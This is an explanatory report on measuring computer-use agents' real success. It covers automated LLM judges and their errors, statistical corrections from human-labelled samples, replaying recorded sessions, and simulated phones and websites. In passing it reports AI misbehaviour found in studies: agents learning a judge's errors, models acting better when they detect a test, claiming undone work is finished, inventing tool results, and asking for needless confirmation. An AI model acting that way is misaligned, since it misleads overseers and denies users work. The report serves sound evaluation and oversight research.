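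The problem could become worse if a company trains its agent with the same judge it uses for evaluation, since the agent can learn whatever the judge rewards. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained versions of a phone agent with different sources of reward and tested them with programs that inspect the phone's state. The agent trained with those programs scored 36.8% on the full set of tasks, and those trained with language-model judges scored 26.4% to 30.2%. The agent trained with the programs had an advantage because its reward was the same as the test. Still, the ranking of the other agents suggests that an agent can learn a judge's errors.

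Nobody can detect these problems from the judge's verdicts alone. If the success rate the judge reports falls from 80% to 70%, the agent may have got worse, users may have begun asking for harder things, or the provider may have updated the model inside the judge. Comparing two judges shows where they disagree, but not which is right, and it doesn't reveal the mistakes they share.

Even automated improvement of a judge needs human labels. Rosset and colleagues asked Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to write the Universal Verifier's instructions from scratch. Its version reached about 70% of the expert version's agreement with people in 5% of the time. When it started from the expert's version, it improved it further. In both cases, it decided which changes to keep by comparing the verdicts with human labels. Repeated runs of the same version gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71, so without repetition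 it could easily have mistaken random variation for improvement.

A company can therefore let a judge read every session, but people have to independently review a random sample that includes both sessions the judge passed and sessions it failed. They should do so again when the agent, the judge's model or the mix of requests changes substantially. The company can compare their verdicts with the judge's to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and use that estimate to correct the success rate it reports for the agent.

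## How can a few human verdicts correct many automated ones?

A company can have an automated judge score 20,000 sessions, have people read a random 400 more, and use the human verdicts to work out how far off the judge is on average. If the judge is fairly accurate, the 400 readings then give a success rate about as precise as 700 to 850 readings would without the judge. The correction holds only for the agent version and period that the 400 sessions come from, and any mistakes the reviewers make carry over into it.

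### Solving for the true success rate

Let q1 be the share of true successes that the judge passes and q0 the share of true failures that it fails. These are one minus the false-fail rate and one minus the false-pass rate. If θ is the true success rate, the share of sessions that the judge passes is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

This is the earlier formula for reviewers' mistakes, applied to the judge. With θ = 0.70, q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.85, p is 0.63 + 0.045, or 67.5%.

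The company observes p and wants θ. Collecting the terms with θ gives p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), so

θ = (p + q0 − 1)/(q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, it gives (0.675 − 0.15)/0.75, or 0.70.

The company has to estimate q1 and q0 from the sessions that people read, and the division magnifies any error in those estimates. If the true success rate were 70%, a much weaker judge that passes 60% of successes and fails 50% of failures would pass 57% of sessions, and the denominator would be 0.10. Estimating q0 as 0.55 instead of 0.50 would then give a success rate of 80%, and estimating it as 0.45 would give 40%. A sample of 400 labeled sessions would contain only about 120 failures, so the estimate of q0 would be off by five points or more over a quarter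 of the time. When q1 + q0 equals 1, the judge passes successes and failures equally often, and p contains no information about θ.

### Subtracting the judge's average error

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. It takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the sessions that people also read. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimator as

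estimate of θ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σ(Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

where p̂ is the judge's pass rate on the n sessions that only the judge read, m is the number of sessions that people also read, and Ŷⱼ and Yⱼ are the judge's and the human verdicts on session j (1 or 0).

Suppose the judge passes 13,500 of the 20,000 sessions, or 67.5%. Reviewers find 280 successes among the other 400. The judge wrongly fails 28 of these and wrongly passes 18 of the 120 failures, so it passes 270 of the 400. Its average error is (270 − 280)/400, or −2.5 points, and subtracting this from 67.5% gives an estimated success rate of 70%.

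The same calculation also corrects for luck in the human sample. Suppose the 400 sessions happened to be easier than usual, and reviewers found 288 successes (72%). If the judge passed 278 of them (69.5%) but only 67.5% of the other sessions, its verdicts suggest that the sample was about two points easier than the rest. The estimate is then 72% minus two points, or 70% again.

Chen and colleagues give the variance as

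p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)(1 − q0) + θ(1 − q1) − (θ − p)²]/m

The first term is the chance variation in the judge's pass rate. The expression in brackets is the variance of the judge's error, which equals the share of wrong verdicts minus the square of the bias. In the example, the first term is 0.675 × 0.325/20,000, or 0.000011, and the second is (0.045 + 0.070 − 0.0006)/400, or 0.000286, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human verdicts. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the sum, or 3.4 points. With the human verdicts alone, the margin would be 4.5 points, and people would have to read about 700 sessions to reduce it to 3.4.

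A refinement called power tuning (PPI++) does better by multiplying the adjustment for luck by a weight λ:

estimate of θ = human success rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate elsewhere − judge's pass rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The best λ is close to the difference in success rate between the sessions the judge passes and those it fails. In the example, 93% of the sessions it passes are successes, compared with 22% of those it fails, and the best λ is about 0.70. With that λ, the margin falls to 3.1 points, and the 400 labels give about the same precision as 850 would without the judge.

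### What a judge is worth

The table repeats the calculation for a better and a worse judge, with the same 400 human verdicts and 20,000 other sessions. The margin with human verdicts alone is 4.5 points in every row.

| q1 / q0 | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered | With tuning | Labels' worth with tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.95 | 68.0% | ±2.5 | ±2.3 | ±2.2 | 1,710 |
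| 0.90 / 0.85 | 67.5% | ±4.2 | ±3.4 | ±3.1 | 850 |
| 0.80 / 0.70 | 65.0% | ±8.3 | ±4.7 | ±4.0 | 520 |

In the last row, the company would do better to ignore the judge than to use either untuned method. The original prediction-powered estimate improves on human verdicts alone only if the judge's error varies less than the outcome. Unless the judge has a large bias, its share of wrong verdicts must therefore be below θ(1 − θ), or 21% here. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the limit is 9%, which few published judges meet. Tuning still helps in that case, but the judge from the middle row would make 400 labels worth about 610 instead of 850.

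The gain would vary widely among judges with published error rates. If an agent succeeded in 70% of sessions, a judge with the Universal Verifier's error rates would make 400 human labels as informative as roughly 580 to 640 with tuning. The best judge in the Android study would make them as informative as about 1,200. Both judges would probably do worse on users' real sessions.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning such a study:

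effective labels = m/(1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

N is the number of sessions the judge reads, including the m that people also read, and ρ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. In the worked case, ρ² is 0.54. Even if the judge read unlimited sessions, 400 human labels would be worth only 400/(1 − 0.54), or about 870 labels. With 2,000 sessions in total, they would already be worth 700.

A company that wants only a more precise success rate therefore has little reason to pay for an automated judge on all its sessions. Getting the precision of 850 human labels from 400 saves 150 hours of double reading, or $2,250 at $15 an hour. Judging 20,000 sessions would cost $1,000 to $16,400 at the OSWorld-Pro prices of 5 to 82 cents a run. If the company already runs the judge on every session to catch sudden failures, the correction costs nothing extra.

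Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The Universal Verifier's published kappas of 0.64 and 0.58 are close to the upper threshold, but the kappa implied by the annotators' first verdicts, made before they saw the verifier's, is 0.39, which is below the lower one.

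The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, yet about 37% of tests on its raw verdicts found a difference that did not exist, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies the correction when the user supplies at least 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for the method to behave properly, but with 30 labels and the judge from the worked case, the margin would still be about 11 points.

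Perfect agreement on a small sample makes the margin of error too small. If the judge and the reviewers agree on all 30 sessions, the formula assumes the judge makes no errors and gives a margin of about 0.6 points with 20,000 other sessions. But a judge that errs in 9% of sessions has a 6% chance of agreeing with the reviewers on all 30. Arawjo suggests adding two invented sessions to the sample, one false pass and one false fail. This barely changes the estimate but raises the margin to about nine points.

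### Tests of the methods on text

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, revealed a random 10% of the votes, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict the rest. The judges were poor, with q1 + q0 between 1.14 and 1.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the interval from the judge's raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected intervals were meant to contain it 90% of the time, and did so about that often or more. Tuned intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average, and Rogan–Gladen intervals 76 to 96 points. The usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from the 41 to 49 revealed votes alone, so judges this weak saved no human labels.

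Another approach estimates θ, q1 and q0 together by finding the values that make all the verdicts most probable. With many labels, this is as precise as the tuned method. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on q1 and q0, because a small sample can produce implausible estimates. The limits are 75% intervals computed from the labeled sessions. In the worked case, q1 would have to lie between about 0.88 and 0.92, and q0 between about 0.81 and 0.88.

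The limits reduced the mean squared error on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers by up to about 9%, which is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Estimating the judge's error rates separately for different levels of its confidence raised the reduction to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

Wrong limits introduce a bias that more data cannot remove. If the company fixed q0 at 0.90 when it was really 0.85, the estimate in the worked case would be about two points too high, even with ten times as many human and automated verdicts. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by using a range that narrows as labels accumulate, though their proofs cover only fixed values.

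A judge may also be informative for some sessions and misleading for others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, give an example where high predictions go with high outcomes in one half of the cases and with low outcomes in the other half. The overall correlation is zero, so the best single λ is zero and tuning it gains nothing. Using the predictions in only one half makes the estimate more precise without biasing it. A judge of computer-use agents might similarly be reliable on short shopping sessions and close to guessing on long desktop ones. The company could then give each type its own λ, if people have read enough sessions of both.

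### Why a new version needs its own labels

The studies by Chen, Arawjo and Shen and their colleagues used simulations and text. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested automated judges on agents' work and found less encouraging results. The main data came from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where a project's own tests decide whether the agent fixed a bug. Li also used two customer-service agents and 1,106 of the web trajectories that Lù and colleagues' experts had labeled. Only the web trajectories resemble computer use, and the judges in the coding study saw only the code changes.

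The judges' error rates differed from one version to the next. The judges accepted failed fixes from better coding agents more often, even on the same tasks. A later check with eight configurations of another agent on the same 250 tasks found the same pattern. One plausible reason is that a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

This means an old correction can mislead. Suppose the previous version had the rates from the worked case, q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.85. Both versions succeed in 70% of sessions, but the new version's failures are more convincing, so q0 falls to 0.75. The judge now passes 70.5% of sessions, three points more than before, although the agent is no better. Applying the old q1 and q0 gives (0.705 − 0.15)/0.75, or 74%, which increases the apparent improvement from three points to four.

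Li found a much larger effect in practice. The estimated difference between coding versions was off by 3.8 points with the judges' raw verdicts and by 19.5 points after correction with the previous version's error rates. Part of this increase comes from chance errors in the estimated rates, which the formula magnifies even when the true rates have not changed. Li is the study's only author and has not yet made the code public, and people have not yet independently reviewed the coding results. But the mathematical reason for the problem doesn't depend on the size of the effect in this experiment.

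Labeling the current outputs of both versions solves the problem, but the judge may then save little human labeling. When both versions attempted the same tasks and people labeled 80 of them, adding the judge narrowed the interval for the difference in success rates by only 5%, about as much as nine more labels would. The two versions succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks, so the judge has few differences to detect. If each version serves different users' requests, the gain from adding the judge is closer to the gain when estimating a single success rate. With the judge from the worked case and plenty of judged sessions, comparing success rates of 80% and 83% would take about 1,400 human-labeled sessions per version instead of 2,600.

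### What the human sample has to represent

The correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the sessions people read as on the rest. Apart from chance, this is true if the sessions people read are drawn at random from the same period and version. Choosing sessions with complaints breaks the assumption, because users complain mostly about failures, and the only error the judge can make on a failure is to pass it.

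A correction based on an earlier month's labels can be wrong even if q1 and q0 stay the same. Suppose users begin asking for harder things, and the true success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The judge now passes 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.15, or 52.5%, which is 2.5 points too high, whereas last month it was 2.5 points too low. If the company adds last month's correction of 2.5 points, it reports 55% and doubles the error. The Rogan–Gladen formula would give 50%, because it uses the judge's error rates and not its average error. It is therefore better when only the success rate has changed, but a company can't tell from the judge's verdicts whether the error rates have changed too.

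The judge must also treat the labeled sessions like any others. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that an agent judge reversed about one in ten of its correct verdicts when its instructions included a casual hint from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might have failed. If the software passes reviewers' notes to the judge, the judge will agree with people more often on the 400 sessions than on the 20,000, and the correction will be too small. Engineers can cause the same problem by revising the judge's instructions until its disagreements with reviewers disappear. Arawjo advises tuning the judge on a separate set of sessions.

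### When the reviewers are wrong

All these methods assume the human verdicts are correct. If reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, and so report a 76% success rate when the true rate is 70%, the corrected estimate will also be close to 76%, however good the automated judge is.

The correction can even make a good judge's results less accurate. If the judge detects the $55 set menu and the reviewer misses it, the calculation counts the judge's verdict as a false fail and raises the estimated success rate.

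A company that has tested its reviewers with known failures can also use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for the reviewers' own errors. If they pass every real success (q1 = 1) and catch 80% of failures (q0 = 0.80), an estimate of 76% becomes (0.76 − 0.20)/0.80, or 70%. But if the company tested them on only 50 failures, their false-pass rate could be anywhere from 9% to 31%, which would put the corrected estimate between 74% and 65%. Having two people read each of 200 sessions carefully may therefore be a better use of the budget than having one person skim 400.

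### Reading more of the doubtful sessions

People can read more of the sessions on which the judge is likely to be wrong, as long as the company knows the probability πᵢ with which it selected each one. The correction then weights each error by 1/πᵢ:

estimate of θ = (1/N) × ΣŶᵢ − (1/N) × Σ(Ŷᵢ − Yᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum runs over all N sessions and the second over those that people read. Suppose the judge passes 67.5% of 20,000 sessions and reports low confidence in 4,000 of them. Reviewers read 200 from each group:

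| Judge's confidence | Sessions | Read | False passes | False fails | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 200 | 20 | 44 | 20 |
| High | 16,000 | 200 | 4 | 6 | 80 |

The weighted errors add up to (20 − 44) × 20 + (4 − 6) × 80 = −640 sessions, or −3.2 points, so the estimate is 70.7%. Without the weights, the average error would be −26/400, or −6.5 points, and the company would report 74%.

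The gain in precision here is small, with a margin of about 3.0 points compared with 3.2 for a simple random sample of 400. The low-confidence sessions have a much higher error rate, but reviewers can't skip the others, which are so numerous that they contain nearly 40% of the errors.

Weights matter even more when earlier verdicts determine what people read next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, simulated a website that ranks chatbots and uses the votes so far to choose which pairs to show users. They used real chatbot answers but a scoring model in place of human voters. Under four rules for choosing pairs, they measured how often 90% intervals contained the true difference between two chatbots, and recorded the lowest rate among all 45 pairs. With weights, the lowest rate was 87% or 88% under every rule. With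 the standard tuned method, which has no weights, it was 86% under a rule that chose pairs almost evenly, 17% under another, and 0% under the remaining two.

Choosing what people read can help a great deal with a narrow question, if done correctly. Spreading votes evenly identified the single best chatbot in 38% of simulations, while directing votes at the uncertain candidates did so in 52%. Adding the judge's predictions raised this to 74%.

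### Why people have to keep reading

Phasing out human review limits how quickly estimates can improve, even after a company has measured its automated judge well. Sargent and colleagues prove this for chatbot rankings. If the probability of asking people about some pair of chatbots shrinks toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual rate, in which four times as much data halves the margin of error. Estimates can still improve, but more slowly. The proof assumes that human preferences are partly unpredictable, so even an excellent judge cannot reproduce every vote.

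The arithmetic for an agent's success rate is similar. If people read 4% of 10,000 sessions, they read 400. If use grows to 40,000 sessions and people still read 4%, they read 1,600, and the margin of error halves. If the company cuts the share to 2%, they read 800, and the margin falls by only about 30%. If they stop at 400, the margin in the worked case stays near three points, even if the automated judge reads a million sessions from the same version and period.

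## Can real sessions be replayed to test a new version before release?

A company can replay recorded text conversations with a new model, and OpenAI has used this method to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. Computer-use sessions are much harder to replay, because websites change, purchases take effect, and a new version soon does something the recording doesn't cover. No published study appears to have forecast a computer-use agent's real-world success rate this way.

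Replay is attractive partly because it lets two versions attempt the same requests. Confirming an improvement from 80% to 83% takes about 2,600 sessions per version when each version serves different requests. Suppose instead that both versions attempt the same ones. The new version succeeds in a share b = 6% of them where the old one failed, and fails in a share c = 3% where the old one succeeded. The number of requests needed is then

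n = 2.80² × (b + c − (b − c)²)/(b − c)²

or about 780. People would still have to read the new runs, since the old verdicts don't apply to them, but no user would suffer from the new version's mistakes.

### Fixed test sets from production work

The simplest way to reuse real work is to turn it into a fixed set of tasks. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* with seven companies, spending about a month with each. The companies demonstrated their work, agreed with the researchers on which part to test, and supplied or checked the reference answers. Their first descriptions of the work often left out most of the difficulty. One company said it needed Word documents converted into a data format, but the meetings showed that the agent also had to work out the phases of a clinical trial, extract rules and check constraints.

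In one task, the agent reads 24 resumes for an internship and picks six candidates. Its score depends on how closely its picks match the company's real interview list. The instructions include a clear requirement (an earlier internship of more than three months) and a vague one (a "passion for cutting-edge technology"). The researchers left such vagueness in because removing it would have made the tasks easier than the real work.

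The evaluation covered 14 combinations of six models and four agent products. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 64.4 out of 100. The same model scored 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex, so a company needs a new evaluation even when it changes only the software around a model. All the agents worked through command-line interfaces, so the scores are little evidence of how well they would operate a graphical interface.

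The 64.4 is also not a success rate in real use. Many tasks give partial credit, and the companies and researchers chose the tasks together instead of drawing them at random. The average gives equal weight to six occupational fields, although one has 23 tasks and three have only 11. Weighting every task equally would raise the score to 66.8, and weighting by a company's own mix of work would change it again.

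Such a set becomes outdated as standards and correct answers change. During the project, several companies raised their standards as agents improved, so work they would once have accepted could later fail. If the scoring rules stay the same, scores remain comparable over time but reflect an old standard. One task asks which heavily funded AI startups have survived, and the correct answer may be different next quarter.

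Companies need better tests. Lu, Xu and colleagues report a survey of 27 AI product companies in which 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update improved their product.

### Running only part of the set

A large fixed set is slow to run after every change. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies this problem at Meta, where an agent that answers questions about data has tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's main benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. Internal analysts wrote the questions based on what they thought worth asking, so they aren't a sample of users' requests. An automated grader marks each answer pass or fail.

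The researchers used 574 past runs from 52 days. They developed several ways to shorten the benchmark on the first 287 runs and tested them on the later 287. The method that Meta adopted relies on the Rasch model, which gives each run an ability a and each question a difficulty d. The probability of a pass is

1/(1 + exp(d − a))

To choose 100 questions, the program sorts all 519 by difficulty, based on past results. It then divides them into 100 groups of nearly equal size and takes the middle question from each, so the selection has about the same mix of easy and hard questions as the full set.

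With 200 questions chosen this way, the estimated score differed from the full benchmark score by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for 200 random questions. A more complex method, which picks each question based on the answers so far, reduced the error to 1.0 point. Meta chose the fixed selection because it is easier to run and lets engineers compare results on the same questions across versions.

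Reusing old results worked worst. The researchers tried skipping questions whose outcome had been stable over the past week and filling in the usual verdict. Even when they reused only verdicts that had never varied, the method had to run 82% of the questions and was off by 0.8 points. Running a random 77% of the questions and ignoring the rest was off by 0.7 points.

She and Lin recommend recalculating the difficulties after any substantial change to the model, its instructions or its tools, and running the full benchmark from time to time. In their data, one day of past runs was enough to choose 200 good questions, but they note that the agent was changing little at the time. They measure all errors against the full benchmark, so a short version can match it closely even as both become less representative of what users ask.

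### Forecasting misbehavior from recorded conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation stays closer to real use because it starts from users' own conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete everything after it.
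2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a language model grade every reply for each known kind, using fixed instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Suppose a user plans a trip over four messages and then asks the model to check the visa rules. The new model receives the whole exchange, including the old model's replies, and answers the visa question. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 such replies for inventing a search result, the forecast rate is 20 per 100,000.

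The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine involved conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts on the Enterprise plan, developers' traffic, and any conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations. If a model often misread attached contracts after release, neither the forecast nor the check on it would show the problem.

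Another advantage of real conversations is that models seldom classify them as tests. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For the standard evaluations, the share was about 99% or more. A model that identifies a conversation as a test may behave better than it would with users.

### How accurate the forecasts were

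Deployment simulation did well at predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused failures before. That test covers nine kinds of forbidden content, which gave 27 cases over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model had failed on any of those prompts, so they could not indicate a direction.

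Across all 27 cases, including small changes, the difference was narrower, with 20 correct against 16.

Forecasting the actual rates was harder. The table gives five of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
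| Claiming to have finished undone work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a search tool as a calculator | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation did best in the first row, where it forecast a threefold increase almost exactly. A company that assumed the old rate would continue would have missed that increase. In the last row, the model typed sums into its browser tool while behaving as though it were searching, and the simulation underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21.

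According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, the method did not beat assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of behavior, but its average score on the test chosen in advance was slightly worse. Its forecasts were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter more, but a company learns which rates changed that much only after release.

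The timing also weakens the evidence somewhat. The researchers registered forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved their method and filed new ones after the release but before they had looked at the real rates. The results for earlier releases were all retrospective.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated setting. The setting accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users. They have since corrected that difference.

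A company can run this check before a release by simulating its current version on conversations that version has already had, for which the company already knows the real rates.

The study has two limits as evidence that replay can predict a success rate. First, it tested only one reply at a time, whereas an agent's success may depend on 20 actions in a row. Second, no person judged whether users got what they wanted. A language model graded the replies for misbehavior, using the same instructions before and after release, so an accurate forecast shows that the simulation reproduced the grader's judgments, including its mistakes. OpenAI had validated the graders in earlier work, but only for misbehavior, not task success.

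Rare harm is also beyond the method's reach. OpenAI says the experiments could not measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Using public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users donated these conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT models. The researchers had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in private data.

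In Williams and colleagues' version of the test, results from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, with an average error of a factor of 2.4 compared with 1.75. The WildChat results were still informative, correctly predicting which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The six categories closest to agents' work, which include false claims about tools and about finished work, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. WildChat has little material of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. An outside evaluator of computer-use agents would need a public collection of screen sessions, and would have to compare it with private sessions before trusting it.

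### When the agent uses tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, so a recorded conversation is not enough to test a new version. If a new coding agent runs a command that the old one never ran, the record contains no result for it. Letting an unreleased agent run the command on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent issues a command, this simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. The team used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees worked with its coding agent Codex. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, GPT-5.5 took over as the agent, and GPT-5.4 played the tools with four aids:

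- **The original record.** If the new agent repeats an old command, the simulator can return the old result, including temporary failures such as a lost connection.
- **The code as it stood.** The simulator can run commands on a copy of the project from the time of the session.
- **Past tool responses.** A searchable collection from other sessions shows what each tool's output normally looks like.
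- **Read-only services.** The simulator can look things up on the network but can't change anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

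That is an impressive result, but the judge was a model, and the team had refined the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. People might notice something that GPT-5.4 overlooks in the work of another GPT-5.4. A simulated response can also look realistic and be wrong. If the simulator reports that a file was saved when the disk was full, the text doesn't reveal the mistake, and the session counts as a success when the real one would have failed.

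In a second check, GPT-5.4 went through simulations of its own real sessions and misbehaved at rates close to those in the real ones. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 but doesn't compare them with GPT-5.5's later behavior.

The team used only sessions for which it had the complete state of the code, so the sample favored sessions that are easy to rebuild.

### Why a screen is harder to replay

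Most of these aids have no good equivalent for an agent that books a table on a restaurant site. The operator doesn't have a copy of the site's database from last Tuesday. Past screenshots from other users' sessions could show what the site's pages look like, but not which tables were free. Visiting the live site without submitting anything would show only today's tables, and it could still tie one up, because some sites reserve a slot as soon as a visitor clicks on it. The simulator would also have to draw a whole page instead of writing a few lines of text, with the small print about the $55 set menu in the right place.

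*MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same obstacles for phone apps. A tester usually can't read an app's internal data, such as a balance or a list of orders. She also can't set the app back to an earlier state, because the data is spread across the phone and the provider's servers, or copy a running app so that ten versions of an agent start from the same state. Many actions are also irreversible, such as a money transfer, which would send the money again if replayed.

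Some requests can be replayed live. If a user asked for a museum's opening hours, a new version can look them up today without harming anyone, and a reviewer can check the answer against the current page. But a company that replays only such requests leaves out the bookings, payments and messages where a mistake does the most harm.

The new version also soon departs from the recording, which has no screenshot of what would follow a different action. In the invented dinner session, the old agent took 23 actions. If the new one has a 95% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, it will follow the whole recording only about 31% of the time (0.95²³). With a 90% chance at each step, the figure is about 9%.

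### Comparing actions with a recording

Researchers often avoid this problem by never letting the agent leave the recorded path. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. At each step, the model receives the recorded history and screen and proposes an action. The program compares that action with the recorded one, then moves on to the next recorded screen whatever the model proposed.

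This is safe and repeatable, but the score can move in the wrong direction. *GUI-Libra* (2026) gives an example with a single screen and three possible actions:

| | Recorded action | Another valid action | Invalid action | Matching score | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second version | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The second version matches the recording twice as often but fails five times as often. On the booking site, for instance, clicking the filter for Italian food and typing "Italian" into the search box both work, but the recording contains only one of these actions.

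Replay can also produce too low a score because the agent can't recover from its mistakes. *UItron* (2025) reports that the same model consistently scored higher when it operated Chinese phone apps live than on recorded steps, probably because a live agent can go back and correct a wrong click.

Recording more than one route through a task helps. For *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older users, people performed each task in several ways. The researchers merged identical screens from the recordings into a map, and an agent passes if it reaches the end by any route on the map. The agent can switch between recorded routes but still can't take a new one. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score computed from recordings and reports that it agrees better with live performance.

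In these benchmarks, people recorded correct ways to do each task, but logs of a company's own sessions contain the old agent's actions, including its mistakes. In the dinner session, a better version would notice the set menu and leave the trattoria's page, and a comparison with the recording would count that as an error.

Recorded screens are more useful for testing a single decision. The company can give the new version the dinner session up to screenshot s13, which shows the notice, and see whether it still clicks the 7:30 slot. It could do this for thousands of randomly chosen steps and count how often the next action would be harmful, such as paying without asking. For agents that work from screens, this would be the closest equivalent of OpenAI's method. The test would cover only situations the old version got into and would not show whether the new version finishes the job.

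### Copies of websites and phones

If a company can't reset a real app, it can build an imitation that it controls. Wu, Hao and colleagues made a simulated Android phone that runs in a web browser, with 12 everyday apps and 16 system apps. A program can read, save and restore all of the phone's data, so a tester can start a hundred copies from the same saved state, let the agent transfer money in each, and list every change it made. Across nine agents, the share of runs with an unexpected side effect ranged from 4.7% to 14.5%, and more capable agents didn't always have a lower share.

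They also tested whether an improvement in the simulator carries over to a real phone. Training in the simulator raised a small model's success rate on the 256 simulated test tasks by 12.8 points. On 59 of those tasks, which they also ran on a real device, 95.1% of the simulated gain remained. They call this an existence proof and not a comprehensive study.

A simulator can overstate an agent's success rate even when gains made in it carry over to real use. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 50% in the simulator and from 25% to 34.5% on a real phone. Then 95% of the gain carries over, but the simulator overstates the final success rate by more than 15 points. The company could use such a simulator to choose between versions, but not to tell customers how often the agent works.

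Task difficulty may also affect how much carries over. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained web agents in a simulated web, then ran them in a real browser on test pages instead of live sites. Their success rate rose by 25 points on tasks with short forms but by about 13 on those with full-length forms.

Many copied sites are also tidier than real ones. *WebForge* (2026) therefore adds cookie notices, pop-ups and network delays to its generated websites, and uses pictures and product descriptions from live sites. This reproduces only the problems the designers thought of, so a payment page that fails only for cards from one bank, for example, would still be missing.

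A simulator can pass runs that fail in reality. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents control real smart-home lights and compared the results with those from an advanced simulator. The simulator passed all 240 trials, but a camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. The lights ended up in the right state, so a check of the final state missed these failures. A computer-use agent could similarly miss an error message that disappears before the next screenshot.

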